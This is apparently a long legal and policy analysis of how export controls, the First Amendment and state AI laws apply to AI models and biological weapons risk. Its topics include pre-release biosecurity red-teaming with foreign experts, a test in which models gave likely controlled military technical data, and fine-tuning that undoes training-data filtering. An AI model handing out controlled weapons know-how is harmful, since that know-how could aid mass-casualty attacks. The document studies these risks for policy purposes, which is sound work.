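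The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. xAI, now SpaceXAI, argued that the law forced it to speak and indirectly pressured it to change its model's viewpoints. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help customers compare products. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. He also found nothing in the law aimed at influencing the model's answers.

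The judge applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, perhaps by showing that the summaries are of little use to customers. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse his decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech in court, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

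A different Ninth Circuit panel ruled on 9 November in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the divided panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It treated these reports as factual commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It applied strict scrutiny to reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions, because those concern other people's conduct, and found that requirement likely to fail.

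The second climate law, which requires reports on a company's climate-related financial risks, also failed strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the panel considered the law a demand for subjective opinions on a politically contested subject, because companies had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, so the state can still defend the law at trial.

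If courts apply this reasoning to AI, a legislature could probably require a developer to publish the results of its biology tests, the safeguards it uses and any serious failures. These are facts about the developer's own product, and business customers have good reason to want them. A requirement to estimate the chance that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the developer would have to predict what strangers might do. Such a prediction combines the features that troubled the panel in the two climate reports it blocked.

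The state could reply that the risk comes from the developer's own product, and that hardly anyone defends biological attacks, whereas climate policy divides the political parties. That distinction is sensible, but the cancer-warning cases suggest that scientific disagreement may be enough to make a disclosure controversial, and experts disagree about how much models help attackers. Laws that require safety frameworks and risk assessments, such as California's SB 53, contain both kinds of duty. A legislature worried about losing in court could require companies to publish their existing assessments, in their own words, instead of answering the state's questions. In a 2024 case about social media, a Ninth Circuit panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing content policies.

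### A request to pause cryptography research

Officials can avoid these tests if a company agrees to keep quiet. On 6 December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. It also reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause that work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies did so. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking agency, disputed accounts of such a request.

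An order forbidding the companies to publish a proof would be a prior restraint on plainly expressive material, since mathematicians write proofs for other people to read. The government would have to show something close to the harm that Stewart described. It could ask a company to withhold a proof without showing such harm, and the company may have its own reasons to agree. Mark and Scher recall that, starting in 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld papers on nuclear fission. One of those papers showed that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements of graphite were wrong, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough.

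A request becomes unlawful if officials back it with threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech on the government's behalf. Nobody has reported a threat over the cryptography research. But VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" after secret reviews, and Anthropic had lost two products because of a single letter in June. A company in that position might not feel free to refuse a request, and if it complies without going to court, no judge will decide whether the request was coercive.

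## Existing controls on biological information and how they reach AI

Export rules already require a licence to share some unpublished biological know-how with foreigners. If those rules also apply when a model produces the know-how, the government can restrict certain answers without deciding whether the model itself is regulated technology or protected information.

### Listed pathogens and toxins

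The EAR's control list has separate entries for dangerous organisms and for the information needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) reprints the main ones. ECCN 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, 1C354 covers plant pathogens, and 1C353 covers certain genetic material and genetically modified organisms. These are all physical, so exporting them means shipping a culture or a sample. Two other entries cover technology, 1E001 for developing or producing the listed agents and 1E351 for disposing of them.

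Like other technology entries on the list, 1E001 covers only what is "required" for the listed item. For a pathogen, that presumably means technology specific to the listed organism, so laboratory techniques that work on any microbe should fall outside the entry. Much of the information a biologist might ask a model for would therefore need no licence, even if it were unpublished.

Most of the list comes from the Australia Group, an arrangement among 43 members, including the United States. The members agree on which chemical and biological items to control and apply the controls through their own laws. Until December 2023, BIS required a licence to send the listed pathogens or the related technology even to other members. It had approved about 1,000 such applications in 2021 and refused none, so it dropped the requirement for nearly everything on the list.

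The exceptions are ricin and saxitoxin, two toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts. Exporters need a licence to send the technology for producing them to any country, "including Australia, Canada, and the United Kingdom", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering the recipient's reliability, the risk of diversion and the destination country's export controls. It refuses any export that would make a "material contribution" to biological weapons. Its general policy is to deny applications for Russia and Belarus.

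The list also changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added a close relative of saxitoxin to 1C351 after the Australia Group agreed to control it. The toxin had been EAR99 a year earlier, so unpublished know-how about producing it went from unlisted to listed.

One software entry, ECCN 2D352, comes close to describing an AI tool. It covers software that is designed for certain DNA synthesis machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. A general-purpose model may be able to help with the design, but it isn't designed for those machines, so the entry probably does not cover its weights. The entry could cover a program built to run such a machine, whether or not the program uses AI.

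### Agents modified for military use

The ITAR cover a much narrower group of agents. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) limits the relevant entry to pathogens and toxins that someone has altered or prepared in ways likely to make them more effective as weapons. A strain of anthrax altered in this way can move from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's, along with its technical data. When a commenter objected that the rule would control research information, the State Department replied that such control was appropriate for "specific weaponized biological agents".

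The researcher's purpose makes no difference to the classification. Two commenters asked the Department of State to make the rule depend on intent, and it declined. It also refused to exclude research funded by federal health and agriculture agencies. A laboratory that studies an altered agent to develop a vaccine therefore needs authorisation to share its unpublished technical data abroad. Purpose may still matter when the department decides whether to grant a licence. The department noted that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, permits work on countermeasures.

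### Rules that depend on what someone knows

The EAR has restricted knowingly exporting unlisted items for weapons programmes for more than 30 years. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that these "catch-all" controls already make it difficult to use American language models to help other countries develop weapons.

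The separate rule on Americans' own activities applies even when nothing is exported. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that a US person needs authorisation to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons anywhere in the world.

### The case that an output can be controlled technology

The definitions of "technology" and "technical data" do not require a human author. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the definitions cover information because of what people can do with it, whether an engineer wrote it, someone photocopied it from a blueprint or a model generated it. On this view, if a scientist in Boston would need a licence to email an unpublished ricin protocol to Toronto, a company in San Francisco needs one before its model sends the same protocol there.

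This is the theory Rozenshtein suggested for information on cyberattacks, applied to biology. It covers only replies to foreigners, so sending the same protocol to an American citizen in the United States would not be an export.

The Law Reform Institute, which employs two of the three people who wrote the Lawfare article on biosecurity testing, tested models from four leading American developers by asking them about several categories of military items. A specialist who had done classification work for the State Department assessed the answers. Every model gave information in at least one category that would probably count as ITAR technical data. The testers used plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards.

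These results support the general argument more than any claim about biology. The institute has not said which categories it tested, to avoid giving readers a guide, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included biological agents. It also did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. Accuracy matters to the classification because a protocol that fails is hard to describe as information "necessary" or "required" to produce anything. If a model mixes correct steps with invented ones, even an expert may be unsure whether its answer is controlled technology.

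### Published sources, ignorance and the missing exporter

The first of developers' three main objections to treating outputs this way is that models learn mostly from public material, which both sets of rules exclude. As with the protocol built from four open papers, the exclusion covers what a reply repeats but not what it adds. Just Security quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing models as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database". The ITAR exclusion is also stricter, so a fact that counts as published under the Commerce Department's rules may not be in the public domain under the State Department's.

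The developer may also argue that it did not know what information the model would give a user. That is a good defence to a criminal charge, which requires a wilful violation, and it would usually defeat a claim under the catch-all controls or the rule on US persons, since both depend on knowledge. But it is a poor defence to a civil penalty for exporting a listed item without a licence, because civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove fault. Just Security argues that the company would not automatically be excused even if a user tricked the model.

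A developer could respond by citing the position BIS took in 2016 that when someone steals data from a database, the intruder is responsible for the release, not the database's owner. Someone who defeats a model's safeguards is a little like that intruder. But the intruder entered without permission and copied an existing document, whereas a chatbot user is a customer the developer let in, and the developer's own system wrote the answer. The comparison would help the developer most if its safeguards were strong and the user worked hard to defeat them, and very little if a plain question was enough.

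The last objection is that an export needs an exporter, and no person decided to send this reply. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". A company can be that person. Just Security argues that the foreign user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter. It also argues that the developer of a closed-weight model has the necessary control, because the developer decides who gets access and what the model refuses.

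The developer could argue, though weakly, that it is like a telephone company, which controls access to its network but is not the exporter of what callers say. Callers choose their own words, whereas the developer's system composes its answers. The argument is stronger for a cloud company that only rents out computers on which someone else runs a model. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that the conversation took place, so the more natural exporter is whoever runs the model and lets a foreigner read the answers, though Just Security leaves open-weight models aside.

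Treating some outputs as controlled technology is therefore a sound reading of the definitions, but the practical consequences are harder to accept. Specialists can spend hours classifying one technical document, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. During the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

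If a company made its model refuse every subject near the export lists, the model would be of little use to engineers, because the lists also cover much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing. Just Security recommends that the agencies not demand a perfect record, but set strict expectations for the most sensitive information and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already provide. Biology suits this approach better than most fields because the list of biological agents is fairly short and developers already run filters on the subject.

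### Testing a model with foreign experts

The same reading of the rules also hinders people trying to make models safer. Before releasing a model, the leading American laboratories test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers question the model about each stage of the work, give it long tasks and record how easily its safeguards fail. Bloomfield and colleagues note that few people are qualified to run these tests and that many of them are foreign. Laboratories also use outside testers, including consulting firms and Britain's AI Security Institute.

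Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco brings in a Canadian, a British and a South African expert to test an unreleased model. None of them has permanent residence or protected status in the United States. Canada and Britain belong to the Australia Group, but South Africa does not. All three work in the same room, so nothing physically leaves the country, and any export is a deemed export. The result depends on what each of them learns:

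| What the expert learns | Canadian or British expert | South African expert |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is already public | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| Unpublished know-how for producing a listed virus, such as Nipah | Deemed export under the EAR, but no licence needed | Deemed export under the EAR; licence needed unless an exception applies |
| Unpublished know-how for producing ricin or saxitoxin | Deemed export under the EAR; licence needed unless an exception applies | Deemed export under the EAR; licence needed unless an exception applies |
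| Technical data on an agent modified for military use | Export under the ITAR; State Department authorisation needed | Export under the ITAR; State Department authorisation needed |

For a Canadian, the Australia Group rule covers most of the EAR's biological list. Bloomfield and colleagues say the rule may be enough for a laboratory whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. But one of their examples is a Canadian who designs prompts about making ricin, one of the two toxins the rule doesn't cover. Any release to her is more likely to come from the model's reply, or an American colleague's notes on it, than from her prompts, since she already knows what she has written.

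The British expert is in the same position, except that License Exception GOV might apply. It allows some exports to a foreign government agency that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. If he works for the AI Security Institute and needs the results for his government's official use, the laboratory could check whether the exception covers the information. If he is a private consultant paid by the laboratory, it is unlikely to apply. The ITAR has some exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that these exclude information on controlled biological agents.

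The South African expert needs a licence for anything unpublished that falls within 1E001. BIS would review the application case by case, and a respected scientist testing safeguards for an American company has a good chance of approval. But a first licence can take a month or more, and laboratories often want to finish testing within weeks.

With all three experts, the laboratory also cannot tell beforehand which row of the table a reply will fall in, because nobody knows how the model will answer their questions. It could have American colleagues read every reply first and pass on only the harmless ones. But then the foreign experts would miss the replies that most need their judgment, and the Americans would have to decide what was controlled without their help. The same problem can arise after the test, when staff discuss the results to repair the safeguards.

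American testers have a separate worry, that persuading a model to describe steps towards a weapon might count as assisting in designing one. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, because testing a model to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That seems right, since the rule requires the tester to know that her service may help with a biological weapon, and her work ordinarily does the opposite. Still, a researcher who could go to prison for a mistake might reasonably want BIS to say that such testing does not count as assistance.

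Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and allow repeated transfers to named people, so a laboratory with a stable team may have to wait only once. It can also adopt a technology control plan, which universities and defence companies already use to limit and record who sees sensitive information. Just Security recommends such plans for laboratories whose foreign employees use internal models that lack the public version's safeguards. Authorisation is a heavier burden when a company needs an unfamiliar specialist at short notice, or wants to discuss modified agents with anyone who is not a US person. Bloomfield and colleagues do not cite a case in which an agency penalised a company for testing, so their concern is mainly that companies narrow or avoid tests.

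### Proposals for guidance and safe harbours

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about export rules and safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Lehane, 2025). Lehane wanted BIS and the State Department's export office either to grant "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to this work or to confirm that companies did not need them. Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy licensing process. Lehane did not describe a particular test that the rules had delayed.

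Five weeks later, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a more detailed version in two steps. The agencies would first publish guidance in which they explain which licences suit this work, promise decisions within a fixed time, and state that genuine safety testing does not break the rule on US persons. They would then create narrow safe harbours through an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Approved organisations could test with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without applying for a licence each time. In return, these organisations would screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits.

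Guidance would be quick and could almost completely settle the question about American testers. But the agencies would have to amend the regulations to remove the licence requirement for ricin technology or modified agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention may limit how far BIS can relax its rules on the two toxins. The proposed exception would not have helped the South African expert unless the agencies counted her country as low-risk.

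OpenAI's broader request carries more risk. If all "safety work" were authorised, people could share weapons information by calling it safety work, because testing how a model could help an attacker produces much the same document as helping one. The conditions Bloomfield and colleagues suggest are a reasonable answer, but someone would have to decide which organisations qualify.

*Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), submitted the same day as OpenAI's proposal, suggested that the Commerce Department's standards agency accredit outside organisations to test models for biological risk. Hopkins and colleagues, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted a certificate from an accredited tester to help protect a developer sued over a biological attack. They were not concerned with export licences, but BIS could use the same accreditation to decide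 who qualifies for an export safe harbour. They also warned that the government's own AI testing centre could not handle a large number of models, which makes outside testers more important.

The best-known federal measures on AI models since then have dealt with other problems. The executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, but according to HSF Kramer the review focuses on advanced cyber capabilities. The order may help a company get American officials to test a model, but it doesn't authorise the company to share biological information with a Canadian. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic ten days later made foreign participation harder while it was in force, and the November rule on remote access concerns computing power.

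### Liability as a reason to test

Export liability can also encourage testing. If a public model provides controlled biological information to foreign users, the developer may be liable for each export, so it has a reason to test the model before release. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against their own complaint, and want the agencies to make testing easier while strengthening companies' incentive to do it. A safe harbour that covered public releases as well as tests would weaken that incentive.

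A company's incentive to test its models depends on which rule it faces. Under strict civil liability, ignorance is no defence, so a company gains by testing and fixing what it finds. Rules that depend on knowledge can discourage testing, because a report showing that a model explains how to produce a listed toxin is evidence that the company knew, and a lawyer might advise against commissioning one. The EAR limit this use of deliberate ignorance by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge and allowing officials to infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts. A developer that has published warnings about its models' biological abilities would struggle to claim that it had no reason to test them.

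## What each classification allows in controls on biology

Export licences and pre-release tests apply to a model after a company has built it. The government could also act earlier, on the data a model learns from, or later, when somebody orders DNA that a model helped to design. The table compares six points at which the government could act. The second column applies if the government treats the item as regulated technology, and the third applies if a court treats it as protected information.

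| Where the government acts | Authority over regulated technology | First Amendment limits on restricting information | What the control would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Export licences for some unpublished data on listed agents | A ban on publishing is hard to justify; funding conditions and laboratory rules are easier | New data that would improve biological models | Data already public; knowledge in ordinary text |
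| Weights | An "is informed" letter or a new control-list entry, but not for published weights | Unsettled; a rule about capability may face only intermediate scrutiny | Copies that someone could strip of safeguards | Foreign models and open models already released |
| Hosted access | Doubtful, because using a model may not be an export | Users can claim a right to the answers | Attackers who depend on the best closed models | Anyone running a downloaded model |
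| Outputs | Licences for unpublished, listed know-how sent to foreigners | Strict scrutiny, if answers are fully protected | Dangerous answers from companies that obey the law | Answers to Americans at home; harmless questions that add up |
| Developer duties | Export law adds little; states legislate directly | Facts are easier to require than predictions | Large developers that test badly or hide incidents | Small developers and most biological models |
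| DNA synthesis | Export licences for some genetic material; funding conditions at home | Little or none, because DNA is a physical product | Dangerous orders, whichever model helped | Unscreened sellers, split orders and natural samples |

The classification matters most for controls on weights, hosted access and outputs, because BIS's power over them depends on the meaning of words such as "export" and "technology", and a developer's defence depends on whether a court considers them speech. It matters least for screening DNA orders, which is also the only control discussed here that could stop both a beginner who got instructions from a chatbot and an expert who used a specialised design tool, if they need to buy DNA.

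### Chatbots and biological models

Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon. Some biological AI models, which are trained on protein or genome sequences, could also make the worst weapons more harmful, for example by helping to design a virus that evades existing treatments. The two kinds of model are becoming harder to separate because language models can now operate biological ones.

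Dangerous biology is a very small part of a general-purpose model that people use for writing and learning. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, sorts biological content into three risk sets. The highest-risk set covers a tiny share of biomedical knowledge. Developers would exclude that set from training data and refuse to give it to general users. A law limited to that set would not affect essays, translations or ordinary medical answers. A court would probably uphold it more readily than a law that kept the whole model off the market.

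A biological model's output is usually a string of letters representing a protein or a stretch of DNA. Scientists publish such strings, so they can be speech. But most users want them to make or study a molecule, and few people would lose a means of expression if the government restricted the model. The First Amendment objection is therefore weaker for a biological model than for a chatbot, even if the biological model is more dangerous.

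Thresholds based on training computation have the opposite bias, covering large chatbots and missing biological models. Evo 2, which Hopkins described in 2025 as the largest biological model, has 40 billion parameters and took 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train. California's SB 53 applies, as ECCN 4E091 did, above 10²⁶ operations, about 44 times Evo 2's total.

Legislators could lower the threshold to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, but it would then also cover many ordinary chatbots. By the 6ND formula, training a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as training Evo 2.

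A lower threshold would also leave the more basic problem that computation is a less reliable guide to skill for biological models than for general-purpose ones. Computation roughly tracks a general-purpose model's biological skill because these models tend to improve at most subjects as training grows. A biological model's skill depends heavily on which data its developers choose. Evo 2's training data, for example, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Swapping some of the other genomes for these would have kept the operation count the same but probably made the model better at predicting how human viruses behave.

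European law has a similar gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the EU's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, a family of protein models. The act automatically classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and official guidelines focus on models that generate language, which ESM3 does not.

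The paper gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest ESM3 model, but this figure almost certainly belongs to the largest. The smallest has 1.4 billion parameters, and the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for one pass through its 771 billion tokens of data. That estimate puts the small model, which researchers can download for free, at less than one ten-thousandth of California's threshold.

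### A proposal to restrict pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a narrow class of new data about viruses and leaving other biological data open. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who helped write the proposal, is concerned about certain models for biological research, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

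The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them:

- BDL-0 is the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions.
- BDL-1 includes the genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Data providers would manage access, log it and limit how much anyone could download at once.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect and whether it can jump from animals to people, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would have to prove who they are.
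- BDL-3 covers transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatments, for virus families likely to infect humans. Users would also need approval for what they planned to do.
- BDL-4 covers changes that make a virus from a family with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. Users would have to pass screening first.

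Data at the two highest levels would stay in "trusted research environments". A scientist would send code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY, an English system for health records, already works this way, though not for large AI training runs. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the terms of access could also bar scientists from taking the weights out, which would control the weights without BIS having to classify them.

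Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, committees would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as universities. Until Congress acts, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, could impose a version of them on the scientists it funds.

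The evidence comes from experiments on biological models. When ESM3's developers removed viral proteins from its training data, the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2, trained without the viral genomes, was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses survive and multiply. Another team, led by James Black, then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. This improved its predictions of held-back human-virus sequences and of which COVID-19 virus variants would escape immunity.

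These results are good evidence that viral data improve a model's performance on viruses. They also show how easily someone can undo a developer's decision to leave data out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that filtering data is not enough to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues therefore want controls to start before anyone publishes the data. But their proposal doesn't apply to existing data, so people could still fine-tune models on the many human-virus sequences already in public databases.

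The benefit depends on how much future data will add. The proposal assumes that the most dangerous data are functional data, which measure what a mutation does, because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) supports part of this assumption with its forecast that biological AI tools will keep relying on large datasets.

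However, the experiments mostly concerned sequences and proteins, which belong in BDL-1, not the functional data that would get the strictest controls. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn the dangerous traits without functional data.

The controls could also do harm in an epidemic, when scientists need to quickly share data about a dangerous virus. The proposal would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That exception would have to take effect almost immediately, because a committee that took even two weeks to recognise an outbreak could delay work on tests and vaccines.

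### Whether restricting data avoids the speech problem

A table showing which mutations help a virus escape antibodies has a stronger claim to be speech than a file of model weights, because scientists write it for other scientists to read and debate. If Congress forbade a private laboratory to publish the table without approval, the rule would be a prior restraint based on the table's subject. The closest American precedent is the *Progressive* case, which involved "restricted data" and was never reviewed by a higher court.

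The government could reply that it is restricting what a large dataset does when someone trains a model on it. *Corley* accepted a similar argument about a program that unlocked DVDs. The argument is fairly strong for a million measurements that no one would read, especially if the laboratory may still publish its conclusions. It is weak for a table of ten mutations, which can inform a reader as easily as it can train a model.

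The highest levels would be the easiest to defend under strict scrutiny, because they cover little data and the danger is severe. BDL-1 covers the sequences of every virus that infects an animal or plant, including many that threaten nobody, but its restrictions are much lighter. The proposal's promised deadlines and appeals resemble the safeguards that *Freedman* required of film censors. But *Freedman* required the censor to go to court and prove its case, while the proposal leaves the scientist to appeal.

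Officials could avoid much of this dispute by attaching conditions to grants. The Supreme Court gives the government considerable freedom to decide how recipients use its money, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) it held that the government may not use a grant to control what they say outside the funded programme. NIH could therefore require a virologist to put data from a funded project in a secure environment, but it would have a weaker legal case for restricting her privately funded work.

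Congress could also regulate the experiments. Infecting animals to measure how a modified virus spreads is conduct, and a law can require permission for it on safety grounds without restricting what anyone publishes. Such a law would not cover data that a scientist produces entirely on a computer.

A law restricting which data developers may train on would limit AI companies more directly. Barthold considers the selection of training data a protected editorial choice. When Judge Bernal refused to block California's training-data law, he stressed that the law showed no plan to "regulate or censor models based on the datasets", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy. A ban on training with certain viral data would regulate models on that basis. Even so, the developer of a protein model would struggle to identify an opinion that the ban suppressed.

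Restricting data thus raises the same speech problem for a different, much smaller group. Millions of people could keep using chatbots as before, but some virologists would lose part of their freedom to publish. Their publications are closer to what the First Amendment traditionally protects than model weights are, so the restriction is not easy to justify constitutionally just because it affects fewer people.

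Data controls could also trigger export controls. If a scientist accepts national security limits on publication, the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research no longer applies. Data in a secure environment could then be controlled technology if they are "required" for producing a listed virus. A South African colleague might then need an export licence as well as the data provider's approval. Congress or BIS would have to coordinate the two systems so that scientists don't have to apply twice.

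### State duties on developers

Three states regulate developers without deciding whether a model is technology or speech. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and generally gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

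An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. According to Lawfare, a developer would have had to certify that its model lacked extremely hazardous capabilities or else take precautions against misuse, which would have prevented some open releases. The three newer laws rely mainly on disclosure and outside checks, so they burden model distribution much less.

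These laws could expose a company that ignores its own biology tests or hides a serious failure. They would do less about a company that openly publishes a weak plan and follows it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is sensible for a single fact but leaves room for dispute when a model combines scattered facts into a working protocol.

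The requirements to publish face the main constitutional risk. A broad victory for SpaceXAI in its Ninth Circuit appeal could undo them, though a lawyer who helped oppose the company expects California to win, according to Transformer. Confidential incident reports and audits may be safer than public statements, because they don't require a company to give the public a message it disagrees with. A court could still object if an audit required a company to adopt the state's view of a contested risk.

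Congress could replace the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the three laws' requirements into federal law and override the states. This would keep the duties but stop states from strengthening them.

In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law concerns unfair decisions about people, so the intervention gives little indication of whether the department would oppose a state requirement to report biological risks.

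### The voluntary federal review

President Trump created the federal review in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, several agencies must develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

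The order does not mention biology, so even a model that qualified for the review would not have to take a biology test. Because the review is voluntary, the president could add one without a new statute. Hopkins had recommended in 2025 that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre focus on pandemic-level risks and offer to evaluate the few biological models that are as worrying as the leading chatbots.

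The review raises no First Amendment problem as long as it stays voluntary. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on the review, so Commerce keeps the separate powers under ECRA that Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that Lutnick's action still created an "arbitrary, post-hoc" licensing system.

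Outsiders cannot easily judge the official review. In August the White House planned to give its details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*, Liu (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes independent assessors from federally funded research centres and published criteria for partners. Some secrecy about a test is reasonable, since a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker, but the rules for choosing partners need much less secrecy.

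### Developers' own tiers of access

Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations. This largely avoids having to choose between blocking vaccine researchers and helping attackers. It works only while the company keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloads a model can ignore these access limits.

The First Amendment does not bind private companies, so Anthropic could introduce these tiers quickly, but a small laboratory it turns down has no constitutional right to appeal. The Constitution also does not require the company to be open about its restrictions. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Fable 5 at first notified users when it sent a flagged biology question to a weaker model, but not when it switched models because of suspected distillation. After researchers complained, Anthropic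 apologised and made those switches visible too.

If the law required tiered access, the government would be deciding who may receive information. Americans who had to register before a chatbot would discuss virology with them could cite *Lamont*, the case about communist propaganda in the mail. The government would answer that it was trying to prevent mass death, not suppress an ideology. That answer is strong for detailed instructions on making a pathogen more transmissible but weak for a textbook account of how viruses replicate.

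A legal requirement could also extend tiered access to specialised tools. In January 2026, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed setting access to each biological AI tool according to its risk (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). For hosted tools, this fits the danger better than a computation threshold does, but it cannot recall tools that people have already downloaded.

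### Screening DNA orders

A design for a virus or toxin can cause harm only if someone uses it to make one. Many people who want to do so would order synthetic DNA, and the seller can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The seller can do both without knowing whether the design came from a chatbot, a protein model or a book.

No federal statute appears to require every seller of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The government has mainly relied on funding conditions, which require laboratories that receive federal money to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the rules that implement this policy. Hopkins expected the new version that August, but the administration missed the deadline.

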